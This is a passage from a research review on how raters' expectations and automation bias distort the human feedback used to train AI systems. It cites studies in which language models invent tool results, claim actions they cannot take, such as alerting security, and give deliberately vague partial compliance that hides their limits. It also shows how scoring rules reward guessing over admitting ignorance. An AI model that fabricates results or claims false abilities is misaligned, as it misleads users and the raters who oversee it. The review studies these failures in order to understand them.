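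The two groups that watched a video had significantly different preferences (p = 0.015). The belief-based model predicts this difference if the videos changed how well people expected the car to drive. The regret model does not, because it assumes that everyone compares the drives with perfect driving.

The difference between the groups had a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This statistic pairs every person in one group with every person in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the second person scores higher from the share in which the first does. It is 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. If there were no ties, 0.31 would mean that the person from the higher-scoring group scored higher in about 66% of pairs.

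If the scores followed a bell curve, this Cliff's delta would correspond to a gap of about 0.56 standard deviations. The cliff-walking texts had an effect of about one standard deviation, so the videos seem to have changed preferences less. But the estimate is imprecise. With 46 people per group, plausible values of Cliff's delta range from below 0.1 to above 0.5.

Neither of these groups differed significantly from the control group. The videos could still have had an effect, with the control group falling between the other two. If each video moved preferences by half the distance between those two groups, each group would differ from the control group by about 0.15. With groups of this size, a difference usually has to reach about 0.24 to be significant.

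Comparing the video groups with the control group would show what raters assume when they have been told nothing about the car. If they assume perfect driving, as in the regret model, a video of safe driving should change their preferences little and a video of unsafe driving should change them a lot. The comparison would also show whether a video can change raters' existing beliefs, which a developer would want to know before using one. The experiment shows that two opposite videos can lead people to different preferences, but it doesn't answer either of these questions.

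The videos, like the warnings in the cliff-walking trial, may also have made people worry more about accidents in general, or let them guess what the researchers expected.

### The confidence filter

The analysis left out 121 of the 259 people recruited, nearly half. Dandekar and colleagues filtered participants by confidence, a choice they defend in the paper. There is a reasonable case for it, since the theory is about people who have some belief about how well the car drives and makes no clear prediction about people who have no idea. Including many such people could hide a real effect among the rest.

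The filter may have removed different kinds of people from each group. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they may diverge if a video affects who passes a later filter. Suppose that 80 people watch each video, and that half of each group are cautious and half are bold. Cautious people may feel more confident after a video of unsafe driving, which confirms their fears, while bold people may feel more confident after a video of safe driving. The filter might then keep 30 cautious and 16 bold people in the unsafe-video group, and 16 cautious and 30 bold people in the safe-video group.

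Each group would have 46 people left. If the cautious people always preferred the slower drives and the bold people always preferred the faster ones, Cliff's delta would be 0.30, almost exactly the reported value, even though neither video had changed anyone's preferences. The example is invented, and there is no evidence that this happened, but it shows that a filter could produce an effect of this size if confidence depended on both a person's temperament and the video they saw.

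Comparing everyone assigned to each group, whatever their confidence, would avoid this problem. The estimate would probably be smaller, because it would include people the videos left unsure. It would also be more useful to a developer, who has to train a system on ratings from everyone who watched the video. Another solution would be to measure confidence before the video, so that the video could not affect who passed the filter.

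### From different preferences to a different car

Dandekar and colleagues showed that people's preferences can differ after watching opposite videos, and that false beliefs can lead to worse policies when both the raters and the agents are simulated. They did not train a driving policy on the participants' preferences. Nobody has yet connected the two findings by training one car on the preferences of people who expected safe driving and another on those of people who expected unsafe driving.

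Raters' preferences can differ without changing how the car behaves. Suppose that 70% of one group and 60% of another prefer the slow road to the fast one along the cliff. Under the standard preference model, the slow road is better by about 0.85 points for the first group and about 0.41 for the second. A car trained on either group's feedback would take the slow road if these were its only options. But if the developers also rewarded early arrival with a half-point bonus for the fast road, only the car trained on the second group's feedback would switch to it.

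## Language models: how raters judge admitted limits and invented abilities

Dandekar and colleagues used videos to change what people expected of a car. People who rate a language model often arrive with expectations they picked up from using chatbots or reading about them. These expectations matter most when a reply concerns the model's own limits. A rater who reads "I can't look that up" or "I've just checked the database" has to guess whether the model has that tool. If the guess is wrong, the rater may punish an honest reply or reward an invented one.

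### How well people judge a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer (its internal confidence), which participants couldn't see.

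In the first part of the study, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

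On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which participants had no way of knowing. Many of these questions were hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right. But the selection doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

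Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. Across all three models, participants ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when the reply contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

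This could weaken the training signal considerably. Suppose raters choose whichever answer they find more convincing, and pick the right one 59% of the time. Under the standard preference model, right answers then score only 0.36 points higher than wrong ones. If raters picked the right answer 75% of the time, the gap would be 1.1 points. If a preference for length also adds half a point to long answers, a long wrong answer scores higher than a short right one at 59% but not at 75%. This calculation is rough, because participants judged one answer at a time and the answers were to different questions.

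People did become less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure", and when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged the answers more accurately. But internal confidence can also be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of newer models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Even a model that expressed its internal confidence perfectly would therefore mislead raters on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

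### Guessing at abilities from past successes

Raters also form beliefs about abilities they haven't seen a model use. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects including law, literature and arithmetic.

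People didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and drew most of their later examples from these. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For random pairs, the predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

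These inferences might be reasonable if the model were a person. Someone who can solve an economics problem can usually do basic arithmetic, so people who saw a model solve the problem became more confident about its arithmetic. The largest version of Llama 2 solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical question.

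A better model can therefore lead to worse results if people misjudge where it is better. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both get all arithmetic right. One can do nothing else, and its user knows this and so asks it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who assumes that this second model can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, will get wrong answers a third of the time, while the user of the weaker model will get none.

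The researchers tested eight models for this effect by comparing each model's answers with BERT's predictions of what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

This difference is tiny. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score mostly measures how confident people would be in answers that turn out to be wrong. The scores imply that this confidence averages a little over 60% for every model and is only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The models are also several generations old, so their particular mistakes are out of date. The habit of generalising from one success may last longer, since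 a rater who has seen one chatbot quote today's news could easily assume that another can search the web.

PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of a more recent survey, reports that the 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff at the AI company Anthropic who took part in August 2026 had similar views of what AI can do now. They differed more about its benefits and its future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of adults who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Among adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff.

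The agreement about current abilities suggests that ordinary raters understand AI in general almost as well as insiders do. But a rater can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular chatbot can open a link or remember last week's conversation, and ratings often depend on details like these.

### Correct answers, inventions and "I'm unable to answer"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people rate a system that admits it can't answer. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions on everyday topics such as health, law and technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written three kinds of reply in advance: a correct answer, a made-up answer that the researchers had requested, and a reply saying only that the system was unable to answer. Participants saw one reply to each question and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5.

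One group saw only correct answers and invented ones, in equal numbers. In the other groups, either two or four of the 18 replies were admissions of inability. In some groups, these came with a short reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

| Reply | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.8 |
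| Invented answer | about 3.0 |
| Admission with a reason, 2 of 18 replies | 1.91 |
| Admission with a reason, 4 of 18 replies | 1.41 |
| Admission without a reason, 2 of 18 replies | 1.23 |
| Admission without a reason, 4 of 18 replies | 1.24 |

The first two figures are estimates. The group that saw no admissions had an average satisfaction of 3.38, and correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than inventions. Giving a reason clearly helped when admissions were rare. When they were more common, the rise was smaller, from 1.24 to 1.41, and not significant.

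A system trained on these ratings would learn to guess. If its guesses are correct with probability p, a guess is rated 3.0 + 0.75p on average, while an admission is rated 1.91 at best, so a guess is rated higher even if p is zero. Nahar and colleagues warn that RLHF could have this effect, although they did not train a model to test this.

Participants rated inventions 0.82 points lower than correct answers for accuracy, on a separate scale from 1 to 5, but still found them far more satisfying than admissions of limits. Mistaking inventions for facts therefore cannot fully explain this preference. People seem to value a definite answer, even one they have reason to doubt.

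Participants may have been partly fooled, though. The average accuracy rating was 3.5, which puts inventions at about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants doubted the inventions more than the correct answers, but many probably thought the inventions were partly true. A stricter test would check whether inventions that a participant rated "not at all accurate" still beat an admission of inability.

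Participants' beliefs about the system could also have lowered the ratings for admissions. The questions were about everyday matters, so participants may have thought that any modern chatbot could answer them. If so, "I'm unable to answer" would have looked like a malfunction rather than an honest admission that the system didn't know. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought the system could do. The benefit of giving a reason fits this explanation, because the reason tells people about a limit they may not have been aware of, but admissions with a reason may also just have sounded more polite.

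Participants rated the system's answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes declined to answer. In this experiment they were right. Half of the answers in every group were invented, so the systems that declined were no more reliable than the one that never did. In real use, a system that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer, and this result can't show whether people would notice the difference.

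When participants rated the whole system at the end, the groups did not differ significantly. A developer who asks raters to judge a whole conversation might therefore see a smaller penalty for an occasional admission than one who asks about each reply. RLHF for language models usually compares single replies, where the penalty was large.

Nahar and colleagues also measured participants' need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Participants who scored high rated the system that never declined 0.41 points above the others. They also saw a smaller difference in accuracy between correct and invented answers, at 0.72 points compared with 0.93 for those who scored low.

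Participants in the experiment had not asked the questions themselves, and nothing depended on the answers, which might have affected their ratings. Someone who had followed invented legal advice and seen the consequences would probably give it less than 3.0.

### When "can't" means "won't"

A system may also decline a request because a rule forbids it. Most research on how people rate refusals concerns this kind, and its results don't necessarily apply to admissions of inability. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pasch, which found that people judged refusals on ethical grounds much less favorably than ordinary replies.

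Refusing a request and admitting ignorance can look almost the same. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of potentially harmful requests in *Let Them Down Easy!*, and their example of a direct refusal is "I can't answer that." Nahar and colleagues used nearly the same words for a system that lacked the information. Some of their participants may therefore have thought that the system knew the answer and was following a rule. If so, the lower ratings for admitting ignorance were partly a reaction to a rule that didn't exist. Adding a reason would have cleared up the confusion, which may also explain why replies with a reason were rated higher.

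Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to play a role while using a chatbot. A participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist writing a book, or someone who wanted to offend people. The chatbot complied fully, complied partly or refused in one of three ways. Participants rated 3,840 replies in total.

Raters preferred full compliance, even when their role was malicious. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic fell between those two.

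The researchers define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no sign that the model is holding anything back. A reply that suggests a safer topic also offers some help, but openly says that it won't do what the user asked. Partial compliance received higher ratings, which may mean that people reward a system for hiding its limits. The study did not keep the amount of help constant, however, so raters may also have found those replies more useful.

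The match between a reply and the user's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than anything else the researchers measured, including the user's motive. This is limited evidence that expectations drive ratings, because participants reported the match after reading the reply, and those who liked it may have been more inclined to say it was what they expected. The virtual dog and cliff-walking experiments are better evidence because their researchers changed people's expectations before collecting feedback.

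Zheng and colleagues also tested six automated judges, including five reward models that developers have used in RLHF. These often gave partial compliance the lowest score of all the refusal styles, even though people liked it best. Several ranked direct refusal highest when the user had a malicious motive. Developers often give raters detailed safety instructions when collecting comparisons for reward models, so ordinary users' preferences are an unreliable guide to what training has rewarded.

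Models now rarely present a safety refusal as an inability. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 replies to harmful requests from 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons. Among the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the system's rules and only 1% claimed a lack of ability. The other 23% gave no reason, so readers had to guess why the model refused. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Raters may therefore have mistaken refusals for inability more often with older models than with recent ones.

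### Claims of actions that never happened

Models also produce replies that claim abilities they don't have. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) tested eight models in 13,600 sessions. Each model had a role, such as the assistant at a bar or a library, but no tools and no description of what it could do. It then received an account of an injury or a dispute, either from one person or through an exchange between the people involved. In one session, a model acting as a flight attendant's assistant replied, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand".

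The researchers counted every reply that presented the model as able to take an action it could not take. The table shows the percentage of replies that did this for four of the models in six of the 17 scenarios.

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury at a bar, one speaker | 1% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Injury at a bar, several speakers | 99% | 100% | 61% | 98% |
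| Dispute at a library, one speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Dispute at a library, several speakers | 92% | 100% | 31% | 33% |
| Violence between partners, one speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Violence between partners with a blade, several speakers | 10% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

False claims were much more common when there were several speakers, but they did not increase with how severe the situation was. They were rare in the scenarios about partner violence, where most models instead directed a lone speaker to a crisis hotline.

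The percentages need careful interpretation because they include offers, such as asking whether the user would like the model to call the staff, as well as promises and reports of help already on the way. Each scenario also had only one wording. The versions with several speakers included an instruction about the format of the reply, which may have contributed to the difference. The instruction alone can't explain the difference, since the scenarios about partners also included it and had far fewer false claims.

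How a rater judges such a reply depends on what they think the model can do. Suppose a bar's assistant could write either "I've alerted security" or "Please tell a member of staff", and that it has no way of contacting anyone. Raters who think it can contact security give the two replies 5 and 3. Raters who know that it can't give them 1 and 4. If a share s of the raters are mistaken, the average ratings are:

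false claim = 5s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 4s

honest reply = 3s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − s

The false claim gets the higher average rating when more than 60% of raters are mistaken. The numbers are invented, and Lee's study had no human raters, so it doesn't show how many people would believe the claim.

Giving a model the right tool doesn't solve the problem, because tools fail. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models tools for looking up facts such as bank balances and stock levels, then made every lookup fail. Their main test used 688 requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With typical instructions, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest, meaning they presented a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for not having one.

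Whether replies were dishonest depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. None were dishonest when the tool returned an error message, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blacked out. A rater who sees only the final reply can't tell an invented bank balance from a real one, and would find the invented one more convincing if they believed that the model can generally look up balances.

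An admission of inability can also be false. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a model that replies "I am not able to access account balances" when it has a tool for doing so. The honest reply would be that the lookup failed. Such errors were rare, with about one case in 688 under the typical instructions and 12 under neutral ones. Still, developers can't fix the ratings simply by telling raters to reward modesty, because a rater who underestimates the model would accept the false excuse as honest.

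### Did raters teach models to invent?

People prefer answers that claim invented abilities to answers that admit limits, and models do invent abilities. None of these studies traced the behaviour back to the preference, so they don't show that the preference caused it. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* covered finished models and did not examine the ratings used to train them.

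Lee suggests that developers train models to be helpful everywhere, but that only the training for a few sensitive areas covers what to do when a model cannot act. For example, a model has learned to suggest a hotline in a conflict between partners, but in a dispute over a library book it has learned only to help, so it may promise something impossible. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, and if raters rewarded helpful-sounding replies, they would have contributed to such promises. Lee presents it as an interpretation because the companies' training data are not public.

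Models could learn to guess even without human ratings. Nahar and colleagues point out that common tests of accuracy may encourage guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that answers 70 questions correctly and answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 70. If it guesses on the other 30, with a 20% chance of being right each time, it scores 76 on average. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring rule would reward guessing, even if every human rater valued honesty.

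Invented abilities may also come from imitation. Lee suggests that models may have picked up phrases from real assistants at bars and airlines, which can often contact staff. A model that repeats these phrases where it has no tools makes a false claim, even though no one rewarded it for making false claims.

Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%, without any new training, by adding one sentence to the instructions that required the model to state whether the lookup had succeeded before it answered. This shows that the model could usually recognise a failed lookup when it had to report on it, but it doesn't rule out ratings as an original cause of the dishonest replies.

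To find out how much ratings contribute to false claims, researchers could run the same scenarios on one model before and after RLHF. If false claims became more common, researchers would still need to know whether the raters had believed them. None of the studies above asked raters which tools they thought a model had before collecting their ratings, so the effect of this belief remains unmeasured.

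A version of the cliff-walking trial could measure how raters' beliefs about a chatbot's abilities affect their choices. Researchers could randomly tell some raters that a chatbot can search the web and others that it can't, then ask both groups to choose between "I searched and found three recent reports" and "I can't search the web, but here is what I know". If only the raters who were told it can search preferred the first reply, their belief would be the cause. If the others preferred it too, telling raters about the model's tools would not be enough to stop them from rewarding made-up searches.

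## AI-suggested labels: raters who trust the system check less

A rater who trusts a chatbot's report of a web search may not open the links to check it. This is automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated system's output with too little checking. Researchers first studied it in people who act on a system's advice, such as pilots and radiologists, and more recently in annotators who review AI-suggested labels. Developers use these labels to train and test other AI systems, so errors that annotators miss can spread.

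### How less checking changes the labels

Suppose an AI system labels a set of documents. A rater corrects 80% of the errors among the labels they check, and accepts every label they don't check. If the rater checks 90% of the labels, they correct 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all errors. If they trust the system and check only 40%, they correct 32%.

| Share of labels checked | Labels still wrong | Labels that match the system's suggestion |
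|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 13.6% | 93.6% |
| None | 20% | 100% |

The last column matters if a developer uses the reviewed labels to test the same system. The system is 80% accurate, but it would appear 85.6% accurate when tested against the careful rater's labels and 93.6% accurate against the trusting rater's. The trusting rater would get the same impression, having found errors in only 6.4% of the labels.

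Adding raters can make this worse. Suppose three people review each label independently and the majority decides. If each catches 72% of the errors, the majority catches about 81%, which leaves 3.8% of the labels wrong. If each trusts the system and catches 32%, the majority catches about 24% and leaves 15.2% wrong, which is more than a single trusting rater would leave.

### Pilots, students and radiologists

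*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that 80 students took part, half of them with the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better. People with such an aid can make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, following wrong advice.

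Trust in an automated aid can start too high and then fall sharply. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of such an aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first but lost trust in it once they saw it make errors. Seeing errors could correct an inflated belief about an aid's abilities, but people who rarely check its output will notice few of them.

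People also monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The review found that this happens to experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not prevent it. Raters who have to judge a long reply for accuracy, tone and safety at the same time may have a similar problem.

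The largest effects come from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

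Dratsch and colleagues gave the radiologists a suggestion every time, so the study cannot show how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, after six weeks, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI.

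The readers also looked slightly less closely at these cases. They fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and held it there for an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are statistically significant but seem too small to account for a fall of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked at the cancer, had doubts, and dismissed them because the tool had marked nothing. If so, trust affected how they weighed the evidence as well as how hard they looked for it.

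Other medical studies have found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the marks and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions.

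In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure understates their susceptibility, because the 560 include the cases in which the AI system was right and could not have misled them. In another 29 assessments, the AI system's estimate led the experts to correct their own error.

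### An experiment with 2,784 annotators

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly studied how people review AI labels. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants had to accept it or mark it as wrong. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI system, but had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the location and type of errors.

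The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether participants who marked a figure as wrong had to type in the correct one. A random half of the participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. Trust is unlikely to be the main reason they missed so many of these errors, because they did even worse on a table where the suggestion was right but hard to verify. Only 21% accepted that suggestion.

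Having to type in the correct figure made participants mark fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The bonus made no clear difference.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, which suggests that ordinary annotators may tend to trust AI.

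Sceptics' advantage depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Suppose a trusting rater misses 40% of errors and rejects 10% of correct figures, while a sceptic misses 30% and rejects 15%. If four figures in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the trusting rater misjudges about 27% of the figures and the sceptic about 24%. If only one in ten is wrong, the trusting rater misjudges 13% and the sceptic 16.5%. With these invented numbers, the sceptic does better only if more than a third of the suggestions are wrong. A developer who recruited sceptics to review a fairly accurate system could get worse labels.

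Beck and colleagues measured attitudes but did not assign them, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they found more errors. The experiment did try to change beliefs by randomly assigning the first three figures participants saw, but these had no clear effect on how people judged the rest. This counts against a simple link between belief and checking. But participants had to notice that figures were wrong before their opinion of the system could fall, and three examples may do little to change a view of AI held for years.

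Time spent on the task doesn't show that people who trusted AI checked less, either. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained when the researchers adjusted for time. People who trust AI may look at a table for just as long but accept the suggested figure when they're unsure.

### Labels that drift towards the suggestion

Many labels are matters of judgement, unlike greenhouse gas figures, which have a right answer. AI suggestions may have even more influence on these labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked annotators to mark the themes in 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, and others did not.

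Annotators who worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels agreed with 40% of them. When annotators could see the suggestions, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 when annotators saw the suggestions as text. A researcher using the labels made with suggestions would get a different idea of why people in New York got vaccinated.

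Schroeder and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored higher when they tested it on labels it had helped to produce. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the model's suggestions.

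Beliefs about AI probably didn't cause this drift. One group read that the suggestions came from AI and another saw them without a source, but both groups found them about equally helpful and agreed with most of them. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees, could explain the result whatever the annotators thought of GPT-4. Annotators with suggestions also took longer over each quote, partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

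Errors in the labels used for scoring can hide automation bias. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI system that was right about 70% of the time. Scored against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. But the AI system was trained on the same database, so it could have learned errors in the labels, and students who copied those errors would have been marked correct.

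The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images afresh, and the three judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous for a yes-or-no answer. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not a significant change. The new grades are imperfect, since the three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images. Still, the AI system's apparent benefit depended heavily on whose labels the researchers treated as correct.

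### Raters who judge AI output with an AI assistant

Some developers now give raters an AI assistant to help them judge what another model has written. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested such an assistant with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers split the raters into ten groups and showed each group different parts of this output, or none of it. They focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

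Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, even though the instructions had warned them several times that it could be wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled raters. A verdict alone did not clearly mislead them, perhaps because they had less reason to believe it.

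Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the assistant was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). They had to reach their own verdict instead of adopting the assistant's. By a later round, raters from the same pool had gained experience and become more accurate without help. Seeing only the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than working alone.

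In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested AI help on a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deceptive replies and unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and used the most common answer from three raters for each question. In one form of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers.

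| Type of help | Questions the model got wrong: correct without help | Correct with help | Change on questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Sonnet was right on about 65% of the questions, so the raters' gain of 7.3 points on those nearly offset their loss of 16.1 points on the rest. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the help made no difference, even though raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of these changes.

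Trust in the model's favourite answer can't fully explain the result for Sonnet. The researchers listed its answers in random order and hid its confidence, so raters did not know which one it favoured. Yet when its favourite was wrong and the list included a correct answer, raters who picked from the list rarely chose the correct one. On a lie-detection test, they did so 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random from three answers. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have independently found the same wrong answer plausible.

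### Too little trust, and trust that is justified

People can also rely on a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement or another person's, even when the system is more accurate. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. Jain and colleagues also found signs of too little trust, since no form of help brought raters close to 100% on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly.

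*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured automation bias and algorithm aversion with one task. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice suggested automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite its correct advice suggested aversion. Trust in the algorithm was better calibrated among 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, than among 702 members of the public. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways before they enrolled.

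Some people rate work lower just because a machine produced it. This penalty cancels out when a rater compares two replies from the same model, as does a general misjudgement of the model's skill. The penalty would distort the results if the rater compared a model's reply with one written by a person, or if developers used the scores themselves to decide whether the model was good enough.

Trusting the system is sometimes the better choice, because raters who check its labels can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a rater who checks labels corrects 80% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the correct ones. If 20 out of 100 labels are wrong, checking them all fixes 16 and spoils 4. If only 2 are wrong, checking fixes 1.6 and spoils 4.9 on average, so the rater would do better to accept them all.

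*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

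The trial is consistent with the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Those experiments deliberately included many wrong suggestions to see how people responded, while the trial measured the overall result in ordinary screening. Radiologists in the trial may still have missed some cancers because the AI system had not marked them, but it helped them find more than enough others to make up for those.

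### When the system being judged is the one that learns

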